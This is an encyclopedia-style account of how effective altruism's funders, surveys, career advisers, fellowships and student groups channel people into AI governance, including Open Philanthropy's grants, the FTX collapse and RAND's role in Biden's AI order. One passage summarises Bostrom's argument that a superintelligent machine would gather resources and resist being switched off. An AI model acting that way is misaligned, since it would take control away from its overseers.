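# Effective altruism's fellowships and career advice as a route into AI governance

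## How effective altruism came to treat AI as a career cause

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. The name dates from 2011. The movement is strongest in English-speaking countries, especially at elite British and American universities and around the San Francisco Bay Area's technology industry. It first became known for its adherents' donations, sometimes a tenth of their income or more, to organisations that fight malaria and parasitic worms. Since about 2015, a growing part of the movement has held that reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence is the most valuable work a talented person can do. Student groups, courses, career advisers and fellowships now lead people into that work.

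Much of it belongs to AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people develop and use AI. AI safety is the broader term, covering both technical research and policy work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, which here chiefly means large-scale harm.

The charity platform Giving What We Can, in *What is effective altruism?*, divides EA into an intellectual project (working out how to do the most good with given resources) and a practical one (using the findings). It tentatively takes "the good" to mean everyone's wellbeing, counted impartially. This impartiality leads people to consider unusual jobs. If a stranger's life counts as much as a neighbour's, distance doesn't matter, and many adherents think time doesn't either. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet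 born, is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists care about such risks more than almost anything else because extinction would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones from existing.

### Choosing a problem before choosing a job

Cause prioritisation means ranking problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are, to decide where to put money and work. People do this because they think some options do far more good than others. The movement's official introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, claims that some charities help 100 or 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If anything like that holds for careers, choosing the right problem matters more than working hard on the wrong one.

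Here is the method applied to a career choice. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| | A disease | A possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1,000,000 | 80,000,000 (a 1% chance of killing 8 billion) |
| Share of the problem that doubling the workforce would solve | 10% | 1% |
| People already working on it | 10,000 | 400 |
| Expected lives saved by one more worker | 10 | 2,000 |

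The bottom row is the first row multiplied by the second and divided by the third, which assumes that one more worker achieves a proportional share of what doubling the number of workers would achieve. The catastrophe is ten times harder to make progress on, but its figure in the bottom row is still 200 times higher because it is bigger and fewer people work on it.

The result is fragile, though, because nobody can measure the 1% chance of catastrophe or the 1% by which a doubled workforce would reduce it. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 20,000, the two jobs would rank equally. The advantage also shrinks as people act on the ranking. With 40,000 people already working on the catastrophe, the next recruit would save 20 expected lives instead of 2,000, so an argument for entering a field of a few hundred people has to be made again once the field is large.

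An Economist editorial, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, also raised the problem of uncertainty. It argued that nobody can really weigh sums that involve billions of people and unknown rates of technological progress, and that extinction is so terrible that, in a crude calculation, even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive now. The worry about margins of error seems right, and the example above supports it. The worry about small chances has less force against someone who puts the risk from AI at several per cent, which would not count as small in any other safety field. The editorial also said that effective altruists had repeatedly predicted the pace of AI progress correctly.

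The example counts only people alive today, so the case for working on AI does not strictly depend on longtermism. In practice, people who prioritize AI also tend to favor longtermism. A reader of the movement's 2024 survey asked why AI should count as a long-term concern when so many people expect trouble within ten years. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes.

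### From Singer's pond to "Superintelligence"

The moral argument behind effective altruism dates from 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that if a person ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, people ought also to give up greater comforts to save lives in distant countries, since the distance makes no moral difference. His argument did not provide a way to choose among charities. According to *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance in 2007 to develop a method. Their organisation, GiveWell, analysed how much good charities did, whereas earlier evaluators had looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least 10 percent of their income.

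MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then asked the same question about working life. They started 80,000 Hours in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a career. That year, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can decided to join under one umbrella body, and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement took its name from the centre, which began operating in 2012.

Career advice in these years had little to do with governments. The best-known idea was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job, often in finance, and donating much of the salary. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, counted 214 people who planned to earn to give, 166 heading for research and 91 for direct work in non-profits. Its table of careers has no row for policy or government, so someone who wanted to work on AI rules would have had to tick "other",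 or perhaps "research".

The interest in AI came from two neighbouring groups. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, especially existential risk. It had close ties to the charity side, since Ord worked there and it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after what its staff described as growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy.) The other was the rationalist community, an online circle around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity. Rationalists gathered on the forum LessWrong, and their research organisation was the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

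The 2014 survey figures show the overlap. Of 813 self-described effective altruists, 255 had first heard of EA through LessWrong, far more than through any other source. Seventy-seven had donated to MIRI, compared with 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Hurford and colleagues warned that they had advertised the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Rationalists may well be over-represented as a result, but even after a large correction for this, they were a large part of the early membership.

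Bostrom's book "Superintelligence" (2014) put the argument in a form that people outside these circles could read. Bostrom argued that a machine could come to surpass humans in every kind of reasoning, that high intelligence does not by itself bring humane goals, and that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. He concluded that people need to solve the problem of controlling such a machine before anyone builds one. That conclusion implied a need for people to take up the work, because money for bed nets saves lives whoever gives it, but someone has to work on an unsolved research problem or an unwritten law.

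In 2015 Elon Musk spoke at EA Global, the movement's main conference, where AI risk was a prominent subject. That year he also helped to found OpenAI, which had guarding against dangerous AI as a stated purpose. Effective altruists helped to start both OpenAI and, later, its rival Anthropic. According to The Economist's leader, they believed that people who understood the danger should control the technology, but they probably sped up its development by creating more laboratories and so more competition. Their example is a reason to doubt that sending worried people into AI necessarily makes it safer.

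Governance became part of the cause as people took a broader view of the problem AI posed. In a 2017 comment on that year's survey results, one forum reader objected that "AI" was not a single problem in the way that pandemics are. The reader wrote that controlling a superintelligent machine was one problem, but that AI would affect nearly every part of the long-run future and was better seen as a way to influence it. On that view, there is work for lawyers, diplomats and civil servants as well as for mathematicians. Ord's "The Precipice" (2020) and MacAskill's "What We Owe the Future" (2022) later brought longtermism to general readers, and 80,000 Hours moved towards AI over the same years. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the movement lost one of its largest donors.

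### How far opinion moved

Volunteers, and later the research organisation Rethink Priorities, have surveyed the movement in most years since 2014. Hurford and colleagues give figures for 2014. *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) and *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) give later ones.

| Survey | Global poverty | AI risk | What the figure counts |
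|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (Hurford and colleagues) | 579 of 813 | 332 of 813 | People who support the cause; several answers allowed |
| 2017 (McCormick) | about 41% | about 16% | People who call it the top priority |
| 2024 (Pedersen and Moss) | 30% | 35% | People who call it the top priority |

The 2014 row is based on a looser question, so it isn't comparable with the others. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of respondents who ranked AI top roughly doubled, while the share who ranked poverty top fell by about a quarter. Outright resistance had already declined. McCormick reported that the share who wanted no EA resources to go to AI fell from about 16% in the earlier surveys to 6% in 2017.

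Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reported that global poverty was still the top single cause in 2019, followed by climate change and then AI. But the ranking depended on how the causes were grouped. When the same survey made people choose one broad category, 40.8% picked the long-term future. Poverty had led the lists for so long partly because it appeared as one item, while long-term causes were split into several.

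AI gained support within effective altruism at least partly because people already involved changed their minds. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 dropped it, a net gain of 29, while poverty had a net loss of 8. The sample is small and includes only people who filled in a long questionnaire twice, so it leaves out anyone who drifted away because of the talk about AI. Hurford and Barnett also found that people who had joined by 2013 favoured AI more than newcomers did. They suggested that longer exposure to EA makes people more inclined to support AI safety, though the older cohort, many of whom came from LessWrong, may already have held that view when they joined.

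Opinions differ more by engagement than by anything else Pedersen and Moss measured. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%. The split was starker in the 2022 round of the *EA Survey*, where 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one. The people who run student groups, staff the advisory bodies and apply for fellowships are presumably mostly highly engaged, so a newcomer interested in malaria is likely to meet organisers who care more about AI than the average member does.

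In 2017, 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% of respondents elsewhere.

Between 2022 and 2024, support for AI as a cause kept rising while agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The decline is tiny, but it suggests that concern about AI had begun to depend less on longtermism, as one would expect once AI systems were in daily use.

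Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. He added that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". The difference between emphasis and funding makes sense if AI is seen mainly as a career cause. A charity that hands out bed nets can use almost unlimited donations, whereas a new policy field is short of people who know the subject, and much of the movement's AI effort has gone into finding and training them.

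### A movement without members or a head

EA has no membership roll, leader or official spokesperson. Anyone may call themselves part of it, and nobody owns the name. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill placed it somewhere between a company and complete anarchy. He called it a "do-ocracy", in which whoever wants something done does it. He thought this had left EA with the worst of both worlds, because outsiders see it as a single organisation but it lacks the tight coordination of one.

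He conceded that although orders are rare, deference is fairly common. People often work on a problem because they believe that better-informed people think it important, even when they don't fully understand the reasons. He wanted more persuasion and less deference, but accepted that some division of intellectual labour is unavoidable. Such deference can settle a 21-year-old's choice between AI policy and medicine about as firmly as an instruction would.

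In place of a hierarchy there are organisations with different jobs. Funders come first in practice, since most of the others depend on them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Community bodies keep people in touch with one another. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and an online forum and supports hundreds of local groups. Advisers, chiefly 80,000 Hours, tell individuals which problems and jobs to consider. Training programmes teach the subject and, in some cases, pay people while they learn it. Employers take them on: think tanks, AI companies, legislatures, and the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI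 Standards and Innovation.)

Donors call much of this spending field-building, because it aims to increase the number and quality of people working on a problem rather than solve it directly. The proper measure of such a programme is its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is hard to know, because a graduate who takes a course and then joins a ministry might have joined anyway.

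The route into AI governance includes so many kinds of organisation that the label "EA organisation" keeps causing trouble, and the political attacks of 2026 have made it worse, so three degrees of affiliation need separate names.

When an organisation describes itself as part of effective altruism, that is good evidence of its leaders' aims. Giving What We Can, for instance, says that it was one of the early movement's organisations and that it remains active in the movement.

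An EA-funded organisation takes money from EA donors but may not share their outlook. The Future of Humanity Institute had a large grant from Open Philanthropy, but it also had money from the European Research Council and from Amlin, an insurer whose funding is not evidence of the institute's philosophy. A grant shows that the donor liked the project. The donor's influence on the project depends on how much of the budget the grant covers and what conditions come with it.

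EA-staffed organisations have the loosest tie to EA. They employ people who have taken part in it, so this label is the weakest evidence of what anyone there believes. Even among people who chose to fill in a 2014 EA survey, 171 of the 966 who knew the term did not describe themselves as effective altruists. Someone who attends a reading group at twenty may also think little of it ten years later.

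Anthropic shows how easily the degrees of connection to EA can be confused. AFP reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in EA's early days and now distances himself from the movement. Its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who works at the company. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and once the movement's most famous donor, was an early investor, though buying shares in a company differs from giving a charity a grant to pay its salaries. These ties make Anthropic EA-staffed, with some EA money in its history, but they do not make it a self-described EA organization.

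### Three things called a fellowship

The word "fellowship" needs the same care. Student and local groups use it for an introductory reading and discussion course that lasts some weeks, is unpaid and does not place participants in jobs. One group's version of *What is effective altruism?* recommends a handbook to readers who want to learn more and invites them to join "one of our fellowships".

A research fellowship is a paid position, lasting some months, in which the fellow does supervised research, usually at an institute. It lets both the fellow and the host find out whether the fellow is suited to the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, runs one of the best-known fellowships.

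A placement fellowship trains people and then pays for them to work in a legislature, a government agency or a think tank. The Horizon Fellowship does this in Washington, and has drawn criticism because private money pays people who work in public offices. The title "fellow" is also used by students who discuss a few articles with classmates once a week, so it doesn't distinguish them from specialists who receive a charity's stipend while drafting questions for a Senate hearing.

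## Open Philanthropy and the money behind the programmes

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune funds most of the route into AI governance. The couple started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and soon partnered with GiveWell. In 2014 the partners named their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project, which became independent in 2017. Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff recommend where it should go. The staff practise what they call hits-based giving, which means that, like venture capitalists, they accept that many grants will fail if a few might do enormous good. GiveWell's method of checking a charity's record would have ruled out most work on AI policy, because the field had almost no record around 2015.

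By mid-2025 Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes. Since becoming Coefficient Giving that November, it has also run funds that other donors can join.

### What the money buys

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended the first very large grant in AI policy, $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the American government on AI and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the staff's reasons. They expected demands for government action on AI to grow, could not foresee the details, and wanted officials to have good advice before the demands arrived. They also thought that national security officials cared too much about staying ahead in technology and too little about accidents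 and arms races. One of CSET's main goals was to prepare staff and students for key policy jobs.

The staff also listed reservations. They worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and provoke harmful regulation. Four years later, critics would accuse them of wanting nearly the opposite. The staff also wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left. He went to the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million for CSET that January and another $38.9 million in August, bringing its three grants to about $102 million. CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder.

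In 2022 Matheny became head of RAND, an older and much bigger think tank funded largely by government contracts, and grants followed him there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million in April 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He chose a technology policy training programme and a research fund. The next grant, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, was $10.5 million in October 2023, which he divided among the same training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and more research. Three later entries, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, add $11 million. Matheny's discretion matters more than the sums,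 because Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement and let him pick the projects.

Other grants support the training programmes and the community around them. Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism a grant of $23.2 million, and the Horizon Fellowship started with about $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received a three-year grant of $28.7 million in September 2025, partly to start a fellowship programme and a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies the funder's database.

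Coefficient Giving also funds individuals. Its *Career development and transition funding* describes grants for degrees, unpaid internships, professional certificates or a few months of private study. Applicants send a 250-word proposal, a personal statement of the same length, a short budget, and their CV and transcripts. Staff try to review applications within six weeks, and they particularly want people who have "deeply engaged" with catastrophic risk or the long-term future. One sample applicant wants a law or public policy degree in order to work in government.

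Cecil Abungu, a specialist in constitutional law, used his first grant in 2020 for a year of AI governance research at two institutes. A second grant supports his doctorate at Cambridge. Another recipient, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree and now tests models at Britain's AI Security Institute. The funder may turn down people who have found equivalent money elsewhere. This is a sensible way to look for counterfactual impact, but a grant can still make only a modest difference. Bryce Cai, who also received a grant, estimates that he would have moved into the field several months later without it. Those months are valuable if time is short, but they are a much smaller gain than a whole career.

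Degree funding goes back to at least 2018, when two AI researchers received a total of about $159,000. Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)* records the stated aim of supporting "value-aligned and qualified" people early in their careers. "Value-aligned" is the movement's usual term for someone who shares its view of what matters, so the funder openly selected for outlook as well as talent.

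Spending has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports spending of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical research and security as well as field-building. Asya, a member of the team that funds field-building, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include MATS (a mentorship programme for safety researchers), BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

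The funder's newest programme pays people to start organisations. In September 2026 it launched a call for founders, described in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, with up to $2 million to work out an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. It is also recruiting talent scouts and offering a bounty for successful referrals. The call responds to a shortage of applicants. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the funder's staff wrote that they receive few promising proposals, so nobody is seriously pursuing most of the useful projects they can think of, such as policy advice in neglected countries.

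### Why pay for careers instead of research?

Asya starts from what people in the field call the multiplier argument, which is that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the work for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact.

Suppose a career in the field has value *V*, and a person spends a fraction *f* of theirs on recruiting. If this raises by *p* the chance that one equally good person joins who otherwise never would have, the expected value is (1 − *f*)*V* + *pV*, which is more than *V* whenever *p* is greater than *f*. One year of a forty-year career is 2.5%, so a year of recruiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of gaining one such colleague by more than 2.5 percentage points.

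That bar is low because of the assumptions behind it. It rises if the recruits are less able than the recruiter or were already doing something valuable. If a recruit would have entered the field anyway two years later, the gain is two years of work instead of forty, and *p* has to be twenty times higher. So the case depends on whether programmes change what people do with their lives, which the funder has tried to find out by asking participants.

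Open Philanthropy ran its first survey between September and November 2020. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports on 217 people, most of them invited because the funder or its advisers knew them and expected them to do a great deal of good. When respondents divided credit among their largest influences, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion platforms. The results were much more even than the staff had thought they might be. They had considered it plausible that a handful of efforts would matter a hundred times more than the rest.

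A second survey in 2023 asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's field-building team was paying for. University groups came first, with 82 mentions, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 and the EA Global conferences with 38. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing had 37.

This is decent evidence that the programmes reached people who now work in the field, but much weaker evidence that they led people to work there. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey is mostly about success stories. If a student group sends one member into AI policy and puts five others off for good, only the first would appear in the survey. The survey also has no comparison group of similar people who never encountered a programme. The respondents knew that a major funder of their field was asking,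 and some of them presumably worked for its grantees.

The 2023 list is also weak evidence for fellowships. Its best numbers belong to student groups and career advice, and we can infer little from them about whether months of paid training work as well. MATS had six mentions and the online AI Safety Fundamentals course had five, but both were young at the time, so the low figures don't show that they failed.

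### The year of a second big donor

For most of 2022, Open Philanthropy had a rival funder in Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which opened that February. The fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, within the year to projects that might improve the long-run future. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it, and William MacAskill advised it. The fund moved quickly and gave outside "regrantors" their own budgets to hand out. By September it had committed about $160 million.

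In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking customers' deposits, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

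Some FTX grantees had turned down other work for money that never came. Others had received their grants but did not know if they could spend them, because a bankruptcy estate can demand back what an insolvent company gave away. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how the loss affected its own plans. It then invited applications from people whose FTX grants had fallen through, which helped them and also made Open Philanthropy the funder of some of FTX's projects.

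The collapse hit Effective Ventures harder than any other institution in the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were legally part of this pair of charities, one British and one American. MacAskill and Beckstead were both trustees of the British charity while they held their roles at the Future Fund. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry and later closed it without finding misconduct by the trustees. In December 2023 the two charities agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to the total they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures also decided to let its projects, including 80,000 Hours, become independent, and then to wind itself down.

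### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

After Bankman-Fried's funding ended, reporters looked more closely at the remaining donor, Open Philanthropy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described Open Philanthropy's links to the companies whose regulation its grantees were discussing.

Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies began in 2017, when it gave OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, had been Karnofsky's roommate and later became his brother-in-law. Amodei and his sister Daniela left to found Anthropic, and in 2021 Moskovitz joined its first investment round of $124 million. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board and recommended both gifts to RAND. He left the board in 2024. Karnofsky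 went to work for Anthropic in early 2025 and was still listed as a director of Coefficient Giving in 2026.

Critics say that people with these ties paid for experts who wanted government licences for advanced AI, and that licences would protect the leading companies from competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies would be able to cope with a licensing regime. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

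Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the money given to OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies, not small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic stake back into philanthropy. In 2025 the press reported that he was moving the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, consistent with that promise.

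The accusation of private profit looks weak. A man who is giving away most of his fortune has little use for a bigger stake, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged it. But if the returns go to philanthropy, as promised, the budget for AI safety grows when Anthropic does well, and people who receive none of the money may still be reluctant to see the company become less successful. Friendship and marriage can create the same reluctance, which a pledge about money doesn't remove. Politico presented evidence of ties, but not of instructions to favour either company.

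Lazzaro (2023), summing up the story for Fortune, described the funder as "covertly wielding influence". This overstates the secrecy of the grants, since Open Philanthropy published them and Horizon listed its fellows on its website. "Covertly" better describes one episode at RAND. In April 2023, the month of the first gift, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another group of funders. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final.

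### RAND and Biden's AI order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section made developers of the most powerful models report their training and safety tests to the government. In December Politico reported that RAND had helped to write it.

Accounts differed on how much RAND had helped with the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee that oversees technology, reviewed the evidence in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing. A spokesperson later said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico described "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to the Senate that September. He asked RAND for a full account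 of its role and the names of staff paid by other organisations.

The letter is a partisan document and has mistakes in it. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, when its money comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He put Matheny on the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, which Matheny had joined in September 2023 but left that December. The $16 million that Cruz cited also includes the $10.5 million gift of October 2023, the month in which Biden signed the order, so that gift can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. (Politico had reported another $10 million, for biosecurity, in May.)

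RAND's role still seems well established. Officials often ask think tanks for text, so that role would be unremarkable if the funder were neutral. RAND said it has strict rules against funders influencing its findings. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a hostile account of the parallel case of CSET, cautions that ties to a think tank don't prove that it or its donors dictated an official's opinions.

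Open Philanthropy probably never needed to dictate what was written. It gave Matheny money to spend as he liked because it already thought well of his judgement on technology and security. A donor who chooses people this way can affect what gets written without breaking any rule about independence. The policy did not last long, since President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

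### How far other donors have reduced the dependence

After FTX collapsed, a programme that lost Open Philanthropy's support had few other places to seek funding. Some faced this problem in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller areas and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had to raise money elsewhere. Estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, suggest that the situation has since improved.

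| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
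| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | Various | $29 million | $50 million |

On these figures Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to about 56%. Most of the change comes from Longview's clients and the OpenAI Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long the best-known alternative, has hardly grown. Many of the numbers are guesses, some grants may appear twice, and the Longview forecast is double the figure for the first half of the year. The table also covers all AI safety work, so Coefficient Giving's share of funding for student groups and fellowships could be quite different.

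Several of the newer funders have financial ties to the AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also took part. Schmidt's foundation is one of the six smaller funders. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. Anthropic's co-founders and staff may soon be more important donors than any of these. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If that money arrives, a programme could survive losing its biggest donor, but a fall in the value of the AI companies would hurt many of its donors at once.

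More donors also need not mean more people deciding what gets funded. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and who rely on very few advisers to find and vet projects. Coefficient Giving is hiring aggressively and planning for this increase in funding. It has also reduced its internal review to move faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

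## Student groups and introductory courses: Harvard and BlueDot Impact

Many people take their first step towards AI governance in a student reading group or a free online course, long before anyone pays them to work in the field. Students at the University of Pennsylvania had revived their club by April 2026, according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), and Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere* lists 79 campus gatherings in 15 countries for autumn 2026. Harvard has both a general effective altruism group and a separate AI safety group. BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit, teaches online and aims mainly at people who already have a profession.

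### Seven weeks of Arete

Harvard students who are new to effective altruism usually start with the Arete Fellowship, an unpaid introductory course. The undergraduate group Harvard College Effective Altruism offered it in autumn 2025 as seven two-hour meetings, in sections of five to eight students and one or two discussion leaders. Students spend about half of each meeting reading the assigned articles and the rest discussing them. The group promises coaching and career connections by the end of the semester.

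The early 2023 syllabus covered global health in week two, animal welfare in week four and longtermism in week five. It also covered the dangers of AI. Other colleges teach much the same material. The Williams College group's *Introductory Fellowship* describes a first week on thinking carefully about how to help, a second on how much charities differ, and a third on whether animals' suffering should count.

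Student journalists Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on the second-week meeting of an introductory course for *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (2023), an article in the Harvard Crimson's magazine. The leaders asked four students to define "importance", "tractability" and "neglectedness", the three parts of cause prioritisation. One reading expressed them as a product of derivatives to show that all three matter. The students then chose among GiveWell's top four charities. One picked cash incentives for vaccinating babies in Nigeria over malaria medicine, and another wondered about growing vegetables instead of handing out vitamin A. The leaders let the disagreements stand, and the reporters thought the meeting felt like an ordinary class section. At the end of the course, each student gets a $10 gift card to give to charity, and a second one if they donate $10 of their own.

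About 40 people took the course in autumn 2022, and the group's president, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed that between 20 and 50 students took part in its regular activities. Those who stayed on found a different balance of subjects from the course. Zazie Huml, who later ran the group's global health work, said that when they joined, the group "was only focused on longtermism and AI". Jurkovic said the group tried not to favour any problem unfairly, though he guessed that more members worked on AI than on anything else. Daniela Shuman, one of the Arete chairs, said the group's main purpose was to get "high-potential individuals" into careers that address these problems.

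The advice can affect what people study. Jōsh Mysoré, a first-year who loved poetry, planned to take computer science and linguistics because he didn't think poetry would do people enough good. Another student knew someone who disliked computer science but continued with it for the sake of impact.

### Why AI safety became a separate club

In spring 2022, two undergraduates, Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack, started the Harvard AI Safety Team, now the AI Safety Student Team. Harvard's organisers had just spent a semester handing out copies of Ord's "The Precipice" and holding dinners about existential risk. The founders expected a club for AI safety alone to have a clearer mission, a different pitch, and room for people with different motives. A student can join out of interest in the fact that nobody can explain how a neural network works, without accepting any view about charity or future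 generations.

They also recruited differently. Arete is for people who have never heard of effective altruism, but the AI group at first wanted only students who were considering a career in alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Organisers wrote to likely members individually. At meetings, everyone ate dinner and read the papers silently together, so they had all done the reading before the discussion. The group talked mostly about research and comparatively little about extinction.

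The separation was only partial. Most of the first invitations went to people who had read "The Precipice", finished Arete or taken an earlier AI safety course, so the new club recruited its members through effective altruism's (EA's) earlier outreach. Their funding also overlapped. Open Philanthropy had recommended $75,000 for Pollack to organise effective altruists at Harvard, and with its approval she spent about $14,000 of that on the AI team. Open Philanthropy also gave the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) $250,000 to rent and refurbish an office for the team for a year. The team is EA-funded and shares members with the EA group, but it doesn't describe itself as an EA organisation.

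In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organisers said that a weekly reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students had grown in three months into two large organisations, with several people working on them almost full time. By March 2023, the Harvard team had 35 members and roughly 50 more students in its introductory programme, according to The Harvard Crimson.

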